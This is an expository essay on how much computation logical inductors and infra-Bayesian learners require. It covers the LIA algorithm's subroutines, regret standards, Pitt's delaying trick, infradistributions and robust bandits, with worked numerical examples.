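# How computationally bounded logical inductors and infra-Bayesian learners are

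## What computable, tractable and bounded mean here

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are mathematical theories of reasoners that are smaller than the world they reason about. Logical induction deals with beliefs about mathematics, particularly the probability a reasoner should give to a statement it has neither proved nor refuted. Infra-Bayesianism deals with learning by trial and error in an environment too complicated for the learner to describe in full. Both grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. People often call the agents in both theories "bounded", but that doesn't settle whether they could run on a real computer, because an agent can be short of information and still need more computing steps than any machine could carry out.

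### Logical uncertainty and the market

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still not know what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons. The input may have come from a coin toss that the person did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the person has not worked out. Reasoning alone can resolve the second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, but not the first.

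Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digits of π. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is 7. That fact then follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other digit, so the reasoner must know them all from the start. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, but nobody has it. Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that one can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

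The classic defence of probability theory has the same flaw. It says that anyone whose probabilities break the rules can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. But a bookmaker can build a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner be safe from bookmakers who work reasonably fast.

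*Logical Induction* sets this up as a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. The reasoner posts new prices each day. A *deductive process*, a program that releases more proved sentences each day, gradually reveals which shares pay out. By day n, it might have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The bookmakers are *traders*, programs that output a rule each day for buying and selling at the reasoner's prices. The number of steps a trader takes to produce its rule on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

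The rule must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in the order. This requirement deals with sentences that refer to their own price, such as "my price is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would leave no price at which the market could settle. A trader that has to pass smoothly from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

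A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices from which no such trader can make unbounded profit at bounded risk. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for successive large n. If no fast program can detect a pattern in the digits, about one share in ten pays a dollar. A trader that kept buying, in stakes small enough to limit its risk, would get steadily richer as the deductive process released the digits. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, and it can do so well before anyone has computed the digits.

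### Realizability, credal sets and regret

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a different difficulty, which is that the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Most theorems about learning assume that it is, an assumption called *realizability*. When this assumption fails, more data may not help. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner who assumes that every sequence of coin flips comes from a coin with some fixed bias. After h heads in n flips, the learner gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads. After these 31 flips, the learner has seen 21 heads and gives another head a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, just as a run of 32 tails begins. By the end of that run it favours tails,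 but the next 64 flips are heads.

A longer list of hypotheses would fix this particular case, but it is much less clear that any list would be enough for an agent that shares its environment with others like itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Bob then plays it, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is known as the grain of truth problem, and it remains open despite some progress. A more direct obstacle is that the agent's own hardware is part of its environment, so a complete hypothesis about the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent.

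In a comment beneath the essay, a reader questions how much this matters. Suppose a black box labels networks of points, and the learner knows that the label is either the size of the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest set in which no two are joined. Both numbers are very slow to compute for large networks. Yet one query can tell the hypotheses apart, because for a network of n points with every pair joined, the label is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. So a learner can identify a hypothesis that it could never feasibly evaluate. Someone replying in the thread accepts the point but calls such examples contrived, and argues that an exact description of the universe is unlikely to be in any class of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could feasibly learn. That seems right about the universe, but the example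 still shows that evaluating a hypothesis and learning it can require very different amounts of computation.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express what the agent believes and leave the rest unspecified. Instead of a single probability distribution, it uses a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions ("convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member). For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this minimum is highest.

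The essay illustrates the rule with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". The player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right whichever question Omega picks, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round and bets. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. If Omega asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that leaves open how Omega picks the question. In the worst case, every way of betting loses money on average and declining loses nothing, so she declines.

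Theorems about infra-Bayesian learners mostly bound their *regret*, which is the reward a learner loses relative to a stated benchmark, summed over the rounds played. In the repeated choices that Kosoy and Pathak study, the benchmark belongs to a player who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. Write V\* for the expected reward per round that such a player can guarantee. Over T rounds,

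regret = T · V\* − (the learner's expected total reward).

Against Omega, declining guarantees zero, so V\* is 0, and a player who bets every time has a regret of 0.475 · T dollars. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the player never improves. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Three limits that go by the name "bounded"

One limit is on information. On day n, a logical inductor has only the proofs that the deductive process has released so far, and an infra-Bayesian learner has hypotheses that describe only part of its environment.

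The guarantees also limit the opponents. Traders that run in polynomial time can't exploit a logical inductor, but a trader that runs for longer may well be able to. Infra-Bayesian guarantees instead require the adversary to pick a distribution from the true credal set, but they don't limit how much computation it uses to choose.

The remaining limit is on the reasoner's own computation, and neither theory's basic definition imposes one. The definition of logical induction includes the words "polynomial time", but they apply to the traders. The reasoner must not be exploitable by any of these traders, but it need only be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues list efficiency among the things one would want from a theory of logical uncertainty, say that their algorithm lacks it, and call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Kosoy and Pathak observe that the earlier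 infra-Bayesian regret theorem they build on came with no computational guarantee. They supply one for a special case and prove that several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard.

The definitions thus limit information and opponents, but a limit on the reasoner's own computation has to be proved, or shown to be impossible, for each class of problems.

### Computable, polynomial time, NP-hard

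A problem is *computable* if some program produces the answer in finite time, however long that is. This is a weak standard. Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The problem is computable because a program can check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, but for n = 1000 the program would still be running long after the stars had burned out.

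A problem is *tractable*, or solvable in *polynomial time*, if some program solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem that needs exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ, is not tractable.

| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
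| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A machine a thousand times faster would extend what the exponential method can handle by only about ten units of n.

Many problems that are neither clearly easy nor provably out of reach have solutions that are easy to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but can be checked at a glance. The class NP consists of the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Gödel's question about short proofs is NP-hard, so a reasoner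 probably can't escape logical uncertainty by finding proofs faster.

These terms only roughly match what is practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial although nobody could run it, and that some NP-hard problems are easy on average or in most of the cases people care about. An NP-hardness proof only rules out a fast method that works on every instance.

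### When a learner counts as efficient

Sometimes a learner can keep either its computing steps or its regret low, but not both. Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016), in *Online Sparse Linear Regression*, analyse a forecaster that may look at only a few features of each case, like a doctor who can order only a few tests for each patient. They give a method whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T, provided the forecaster may look at slightly more features than the rule it competes with. The method keeps separate statistics for every possible selection of features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 tests out of 100. They also prove that no method with polynomial running time per round can achieve comparably low regret, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

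A learner is not necessarily efficient just because each decision takes time polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds T, and its regret grows more slowly than T. Almost any learner can meet this natural standard by stalling. Suppose a problem of size n requires one computation of 2ⁿ steps, after which the learner plays well. The learner can play a default action for the first 2ⁿ rounds and only then do the computation. With n = 50 and one round a second, this wait would last about 36 million years. The running time is still polynomial in the number of rounds, because by then at least 2ⁿ rounds have been played. The regret from the wait is at most 2ⁿ times the largest possible loss in a round, which is fixed for any given problem and so becomes negligible relative to T as T goes to infinity.

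This is Pitt's delaying trick, named after Leonard Pitt. It comes from an older theory of learning, identification in the limit, in which a learner sees an endless stream of data and only has to settle on the right answer eventually. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) notes that delays make each update fast while the total time spent remains infinite. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) describes a similar "cheap trick", in which the learner stops after a number of steps polynomial in the amount of data and returns the first candidate it has not yet discarded. The learner still reaches the right answer eventually, but until then its guess may contradict data it has already seen. Nearly fifty years after the theory began, *Efficiency in the Identification in the Limit Learning Paradigm* (Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka, 2016) still described the best way to build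 efficiency into it as an open problem.

Where there is a regret to measure, a stricter standard closes the loophole. Kosoy and Pathak, who take it from Foster and colleagues, call a learner computationally efficient if it meets two conditions, where n is the length of the problem's description:

- its running time is polynomial in n and T;
- its regret is at most a polynomial in n times T^(1−α), for some fixed constant α greater than 0.

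The polynomial factor rules out the stalling learner because the bound must hold at every T, including those within the waiting period. Take α = ½, which allows regret to grow as the square root of T, and let the polynomial be n². For n = 50 and T = 2⁵⁰, the bound allows a regret of 2,500 × 2²⁵, or about 84 billion. A learner that has spent all 2⁵⁰ rounds on a worthless default action, losing one unit each time, has a regret of about 1.1 quadrillion, roughly 13,000 times the bound. With a larger polynomial or a smaller α, the learner still fails, but at a larger n, since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any polynomial in n times 2^((1−α)n).

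Hardness results still use this standard. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (2025) restates the impossibility proof for the forecasting problem in the same terms, then gives a learner that runs in polynomial time and has low regret if the features satisfy extra conditions.

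## How much computation the logical induction algorithm uses

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm called LIA. Each day, LIA runs a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. LIA is computable, but even one of the early days would take too long to finish in practice. Most of the computation goes into brute-force searches, which are needed because of the exact definition of a trader that beats the market.

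### What it means to exploit a market

A *world* is a labelling of every sentence as true or false. On day n, a world is *plausible* if its labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence the deductive process has released so far is true in it. A plausible world may still contradict arithmetic, because the deductive process may not have reached the proof that exposes the contradiction. The definition has to allow this because no program can tell in general whether a sentence is consistent with arithmetic, but a program can always check finitely many labels against finitely many released sentences.

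Write Vₙ(W) for a trader's net worth in world W after n days of trading. This is its cash, which may be negative, plus a dollar for each share it holds in a sentence that is true in W, minus a dollar for each such share it has sold. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of numbers

{ Vₙ(W) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

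Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, where the trader is down $4.50. From day 10 on, it is true in every plausible world, so the trader is up 50 cents for each share it has bought. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the same purchases would not count as exploitation, because the trader's possible losses would also grow without limit. After n days, its net worth could be as low as −n/2 dollars or as high as n/2 dollars.

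A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares only in sentences that are never proved. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, A and B, neither of which has a proof, although "A or B" does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. At first it may lose the $5, since A and B might both be false. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, its profit grows without limit. To prevent this, the algorithm has to consider combinations of truth values rather than one sentence at a time, and the number of combinations doubles with each new sentence.

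### TradingFirm combines the traders

LIA has to defend against every polynomial-time trader, so it needs a list of them, but there is no general method for telling whether a program runs in polynomial time. The first of LIA's subroutines, TradingFirm, instead lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for at most as many steps as the paired polynomial allows. With the polynomial n² + 5, for example, the program gets 105 steps on day 10. If the program hasn't produced a valid trading rule by then, it makes no trade that day. The list therefore contains only polynomial-time traders, and it includes all of them because each is paired at some point with a polynomial large enough to let it finish.

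A trading rule is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy, given the prices. Traders build these formulas from prices and fractions, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can't divide by zero. One simple rule takes a sentence and its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the difference in price. It makes money from any such difference, whatever the sentence is about.

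On day n, TradingFirm adds together the formulas of the first n traders, so trader k joins on day k. If the traders had equal shares in one fund, one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains. For example, if one trader lost $2 a day and another gained $1 a day, prices that stopped the two from making money overall might still let the second get rich. TradingFirm therefore includes many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so the copy of trader 3 with a $4 budget has weight 1/128.

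A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars and has weight 2^(−k−b) in the mixture. The sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over every k and b is 2, so the mixture can lose at most $2 from the other traders. If any trader exploits the market, the mixture therefore does too, though perhaps with a tiny fraction of that trader's profit. In a comment beneath Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Oscar Cunningham calls the mixture a "super-bookie" and says it is computable but not efficiently computable.

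### Budgeter limits the losses

The second subroutine, Budgeter, keeps each copy within its budget. For each plausible world, it works out how much money the trader has left and how much today's order would lose. It then multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss in W ÷ money left in W).

Suppose the budget is $5, and in one plausible world the trader is already down $3, leaving $2. If today's order would lose $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. If on any earlier day the trader's uncut orders would have used up the whole budget in some plausible world, Budgeter stops that copy from trading.

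A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses. Some copy of the trader has a budget that exceeds this limit, so Budgeter never changes that copy's trades. Nobody can know the limit in advance, so TradingFirm has to include a copy for every budget.

Budgeter is the only one of the three subroutines that uses logic. The other two would work the same way if the sentences were unrelated. Even Budgeter doesn't interpret the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate what LIA receives from a theorem prover with a list such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The numbers stand for basic sentences, which aren't built from other sentences using "and", "or" or "not".

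### MarketMaker sets the prices

The third subroutine, MarketMaker, takes the mixture's formula for day n and searches for prices at which the mixture gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, meaning any assignment of true or false to the sentences, even an inconsistent one. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1, the mixture can't gain more than a dollar in total.

Such prices exist because the formulas are continuous. Starting from some list of prices, MarketMaker could adjust each one by the number of shares the mixture would buy, raising the price for purchases and lowering it for sales, while keeping it between $0 and $1. For example, a mixture might trade only one sentence and buy ⅔ − p shares at a price of p dollars. At 50 cents it buys a sixth of a share, so the price rises to about 67 cents. At exactly two thirds of a dollar it buys nothing, so the price doesn't change.

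With m sentences, a list of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the adjustment moves each point of the cube to another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point, each sentence is in one of these positions:

- the mixture doesn't trade it;
- the mixture buys it at $1, which can't make a profit;
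- the mixture sells it at $0, which can't make a profit either.

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't give its location. The point's coordinates may not be fractions, in which case no program could write them out in full. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use prices close to the fixed point. By continuity, the mixture's gain stays below 2^(−n) at all prices near enough to it, and some of those prices are always fractions. MarketMaker goes through every possible list of fractional prices until one keeps the gain below that bound. The search is certain to end, which is enough to prove computability.

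The bounds on the mixture also limit how much a trader can make from LIA. The mixture never gains more than $1, and the other copies never cost it more than $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can make at most $3 after scaling by its weight, or 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars before scaling. For trader 20 with a $10 budget, the limit is about $3.2 billion. The criterion allows this, since it rules out only unbounded profits. But it means that LIA can spend a very long time mispricing the sentences a given trader profits from before it has to correct itself.

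### The cost of a single day

Suppose that the mixture trades 20 sentences on some day and that MarketMaker tries prices in whole cents. The paper fixes no such grid, so this is only an illustration. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, from $0 to $1, which makes

101²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ lists of prices.

MarketMaker has to test each list in every world, and 20 sentences can be true or false in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways. A full search therefore takes about 10⁴⁶ evaluations of the mixture's formula. At a billion billion evaluations a second, it would take about 30 billion times the age of the universe. Adding one more sentence would multiply the work by 202.

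Whole cents also soon become too coarse. In the example of the mixture that buys ⅔ − p shares, the nearest whole-cent prices are 66 and 67 cents. At 67 cents, the mixture sells 1/300 of a share and gains 0.22 cents if the sentence is false. At 66 cents, it buys 1/150 of a share and gains 0.23 cents if the sentence is true. The limit on day 8 is 0.39 cents, so either price passes. On day 9 the limit falls to 0.20 cents, and no whole-cent price passes any longer.

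The limit halves every day, so the grid has to become about twice as fine every day. With 20 sentences, each doubling multiplies the number of lists by about a million. If the mixture trades n sentences on day n and its formulas are no steeper than the one in the example, MarketMaker needs roughly 2ⁿ prices for each sentence, which makes roughly 2^(n²) lists. On day 20 that is about 10¹²⁰ lists rather than 10⁴⁰. Steeper formulas need an even finer grid, because a small change in price then makes a large change in the order.

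MarketMaker can avoid going through a million worlds for each list of prices. Because it allows for inconsistent worlds, it can treat each sentence separately, choose whichever label gives the mixture the larger gain, and add up the 20 results. This cuts the example from 10⁴⁶ evaluations to about 2 × 10⁴¹ much smaller calculations. The machine would still need more than half a million times the age of the universe, because the number of price lists is the same.

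Budgeter can't use this shortcut, because its worlds have to be consistent. A trader that holds one share in a sentence and one in its negation has a dollar's worth of shares in every plausible world. If Budgeter treated the two shares separately, it would allow for both being worthless. To find out which labels can occur together, Budgeter tries every assignment of true or false to the basic sentences and checks which assignments agree with everything released so far. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If the list of released sentences contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, its length grows exponentially with n, and so can the number of basic sentences in it. The number of ways to label those basic sentences can then grow like 2^(2ⁿ).

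A less obvious source of computation in TradingFirm is the number of budgets. Each trader has one copy per budget, and the list of budgets is infinite, so TradingFirm computes a cap, Cₙ, on everything the trader could have traded by day n at any prices. Copies with budgets above the cap never run short of money and all behave alike, so TradingFirm can handle them together. It adds up the copies below the cap one at a time. The cap can be huge, because the language for trading rules lets a trader define a number and then reuse it. A trader can write "v₁ = 2", then "v₂ = v₁ · v₁", then "v₃ = v₂ · v₂" and so on, and order the number of shares given by the last line. Eleven such lines produce 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, and TradingFirm would have to write out at least that many copies of this one trader.

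This computation is also avoidable. The weight of a copy halves with each extra dollar of budget, so the copies with budgets above log₂ Cₙ + n together gain or lose at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. TradingFirm could leave them out that day and the proof would still work. On day 20, it would then need about a thousand copies of the trader.

The traders' time limits are harder to get around. Each trader on the list runs in polynomial time, but the exponents of the polynomials have no upper limit. If trader k may take n^k steps, the twentieth trader may use 20²⁰ steps on day 20, which would take more than three billion years at a billion steps a second. Reordering the list could delay the high exponents a long time, but they must all appear eventually. The list pairs a program that never stops with n², n³ and every higher power, and TradingFirm runs each of these pairs for its full time limit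 every day from the day it joins. LIA's running time per day therefore outgrows every polynomial, whatever the order of the list, even without counting the work of Budgeter and MarketMaker.

### Running time from day to day

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the fractions. They say they chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm fast. They expect some trade-off between how long a logical inductor runs each day and how many days its prices take to settle, which they leave to others to work out.

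The order in which TradingFirm lists traders strongly affects when each one joins the mixture and how much weight it gets. Suppose it lists programs from shortest to longest. There are about 10³⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, or roughly a dozen characters of text. A typical 100-bit program would therefore join no earlier than day 10³⁰, with a weight so small that writing it as a decimal would take more than 10²⁹ zeros. Someone who already knew which traders were useful could put them first, but LIA can find this out only by running them.

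A "day" is also only a label for one round of the algorithm, and relabelling the rounds can change which traders are unable to exploit the market. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we read a logical inductor's prices and the deductive process only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth reading falls on day 2^(2ⁿ), the result is a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. If an exponential-time trader could exploit it, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by copying that trader on those days and doing nothing on all the others. The copying would take only polynomial time because the number of steps the exponential-time trader takes for the nth reading is small compared with the day number 2^(2ⁿ). But no polynomial-time trader can exploit the original market, because it is a logical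 inductor.

The program hasn't changed, but it now counts as resisting much stronger traders, and each reading takes much more computation. The fifth reading falls on day 4,294,967,296. A figure for the computation per day therefore means little unless we also know which traders the prices have to resist by that day. The choice of polynomial time is itself a convenience, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say "is not crucial to the definition". A market that had to resist only linear-time traders would need less computation.

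People discussing the algorithm on a forum have described its running time as super-exponential but primitive recursive. It is super-exponential because the number of lists of prices, 2^(n²), grows faster than any fixed number to the power n. A *primitive recursive* function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose length is known before they start. MarketMaker's search continues until it finds prices that pass, but a program can calculate a limit on the search beforehand. It uses the mixture's formula to work out how steep the formula could be, and hence how fine a grid is certain to contain prices that pass. The deductive process and the listing of traders must also be primitive recursive, and in ordinary cases they are.

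This upper bound is very weak. It rules out only functions that grow extremely fast, such as the Ackermann function, which is computable but not by any program with such loops. Even the sequence 2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on, whose fifth term has 19,729 digits, is primitive recursive. A sharper bound would first require fixing the order of the traders, the deductive process and the method of searching for prices, all of which are deliberately left open in the 2016 paper.

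The 2017 paper introduces its main theorem by calling the criterion "feasible", which can mislead, because the theorem shows only that some computable sequence of prices satisfies it. In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". They think the right comparison is with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run. Practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors use the same basic idea as Solomonoff induction, and they often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that LIA will also lead to practical methods, perhaps with a limited subject matter, a small set of very fast traders, and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent in place of the search for prices. They wrote that it would take experiments to find out whether this would produce good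 probabilities.

### Choosing what to think about

A slow algorithm may still be useful if its user can focus it on a particular question, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that LIA offers no obvious way to do this. For example, someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct LIA's computation to sentences relevant to it. On any given day, LIA computes prices only for sentences that the mixture trades and sets all other prices to zero by default. The conjecture therefore has no meaningful price until a trader on the list happens to trade it, and until then LIA spends its time on the sentences that other traders trade.

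"Logical Induction" counts this as a failure to meet one of its requirements for a theory of logical uncertainty, separate from the failure to be efficient. A reasoner with limited time should spend it on claims that affect its decisions and stop once the right decision is clear. The paper suggests, as a purely speculative idea, that another algorithm might direct the reasoning. That algorithm would consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are likely to be related, and would sometimes decide to train it further.

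In the comments on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield regretted that the theory offered so little insight into what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which Corfield found one of the most interesting parts of the subject. The mathematician Mike Shulman wondered whether the problem was specific to this algorithm or more general. Shulman suggested that if no algorithm could be steered, the reason might be that nobody can tell in advance which statements are logically related, which would fit the way distant fields of mathematics keep turning out to overlap.

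Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor picks up some of these relations. Suppose a fast program can write out two series of hard statements, about quite different kinds of object, such that the nth statement in one is usually true when the nth in the other is. The inductor's prices for the two will come to move together, except where it has found a way to predict the exceptions. Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. But Benson-Tilsen added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, then some trader uses it, and the prices must eventually become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements. LIA would not include that trader until it reached it on its list of traders.

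## What infra-Bayesian theorems guarantee and leave uncomputed

Most infra-Bayesian theorems show that a learner loses little reward if it repeatedly picks the best option from a huge or infinite set. They don't bound how long it takes to find that option. LIA is slow, but Garrabrant and colleagues wrote out its steps, so readers can count them.

### Beliefs that keep track of other branches

The *lower expectation* of a bet is its worst-case expected payoff under a credal set. Suppose the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains has a lower expectation of $3, and a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry has a lower expectation of $4. Someone who holds both tickets is certain to receive $10. This is more than the $7 sum of the two lower expectations because the worst case for one ticket is the best case for the other.

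This complicates learning from observations, because the obvious way to update a credal set, updating each of its distributions separately, can go wrong. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy set out the theory online in 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, and their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives an example. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no idea which.

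| Environment | Reward if the coin lands heads | Reward if the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 for saying "heads", 0 for "tails" | 1 for saying "tails", 0 for "heads" |
| REVERSE HEADS | 1 for saying "tails", 0 for "heads" | 0.5 for saying either |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that always says "tails" expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. An agent that always names the side it sees expects 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Among plans that don't randomise, always saying "tails" therefore has the best worst case.

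Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so updating them separately rules out neither. Each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both words have a worst case of 0. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails" and may abandon the plan it had correctly chosen.

The remedy is to store two extra numbers for each environment. One is a scale, the probability that the environment gave to what the agent saw. The other is an offset, the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen. For COPY the scale is ½ and the offset is 0.5, because the agent would have earned 1 half the time by saying "tails" on tails. For REVERSE HEADS the scale is ½ and the offset is 0.25. The agent then compares

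- saying "heads": the lower of ½ · 1 + 0.5 and ½ · 0 + 0.25, which is 0.25;
- saying "tails": the lower of ½ · 0 + 0.5 and ½ · 1 + 0.25, which is 0.5.

It says "tails", as planned.

A probability distribution P together with a scale λ and an offset b is an *affine measure*. An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of affine measures, and the lower expectation of a reward f is the minimum, over the set, of

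λ · (expected value of f under P) + b.

By convention, a reward that is always 0 must have a lower expectation of 0, and a reward that is always 1 must have a lower expectation of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. After the coin lands heads, the values for constant rewards of 0 and 1 are 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from everything and divides by 0.5. This leaves COPY with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. The belief started as a credal set and stopped being one after a single observation. (Newer expositions, such as *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, go beyond credal sets with related objects called contributions and supracontributions.)

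Storing the numbers takes little memory if the agent is choosing between only a few environments, since each needs one scale and one offset. But a belief that leaves 50 yes-or-no facts open can involve 2⁵⁰ environments (about a million billion), each with its own offset.

Working out the offsets can also take a lot of computation, because they depend on what the agent would have done in the other branches. Suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails. The offsets before rescaling are then 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. With these offsets, saying "heads" on heads has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so "heads" is now the better answer. The agent can't decide what to say in one branch without knowing its plan for the other. After 20 yes-or-no observations there are about a million branches, and after 50 there are about a million billion.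 Diffractor and Vanessa define the update for infradistributions in general, without bounding the time needed to compute it.

### Robust bandits

The main regret theorems avoid this problem by studying decisions that start afresh each round. In a *robust bandit*, the learner knows the available arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each arm and outcome, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from the class and doesn't reveal it. Each round then goes as follows:

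- the learner picks an arm;
- the adversary, having seen the arm, picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for it;
- the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward.

The adversary can't change the hypothesis, but its choices within the credal sets may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward under the true hypothesis. The benchmark reward per round, V\*, is the value of the best arm.

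Kosoy's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which introduced the problem, gives the example of setting a town's traffic lights. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day the learner chooses how long each light stays red or green, then counts the trips on each road. The average number of leisure trips the residents make is fixed but unknown to the learner. How they divide those trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights.

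Standard methods don't cover this case. Stochastic bandits require each arm to have a fixed average reward, but here the averages drift. Adversarial bandits allow drift, but with infinitely many arms they need the reward to vary smoothly from one arm to the next. Here the reward might jump, because drivers might all change their route when a red light gets one second longer. The robust bandit needs only the total number of trips to be stable on average.

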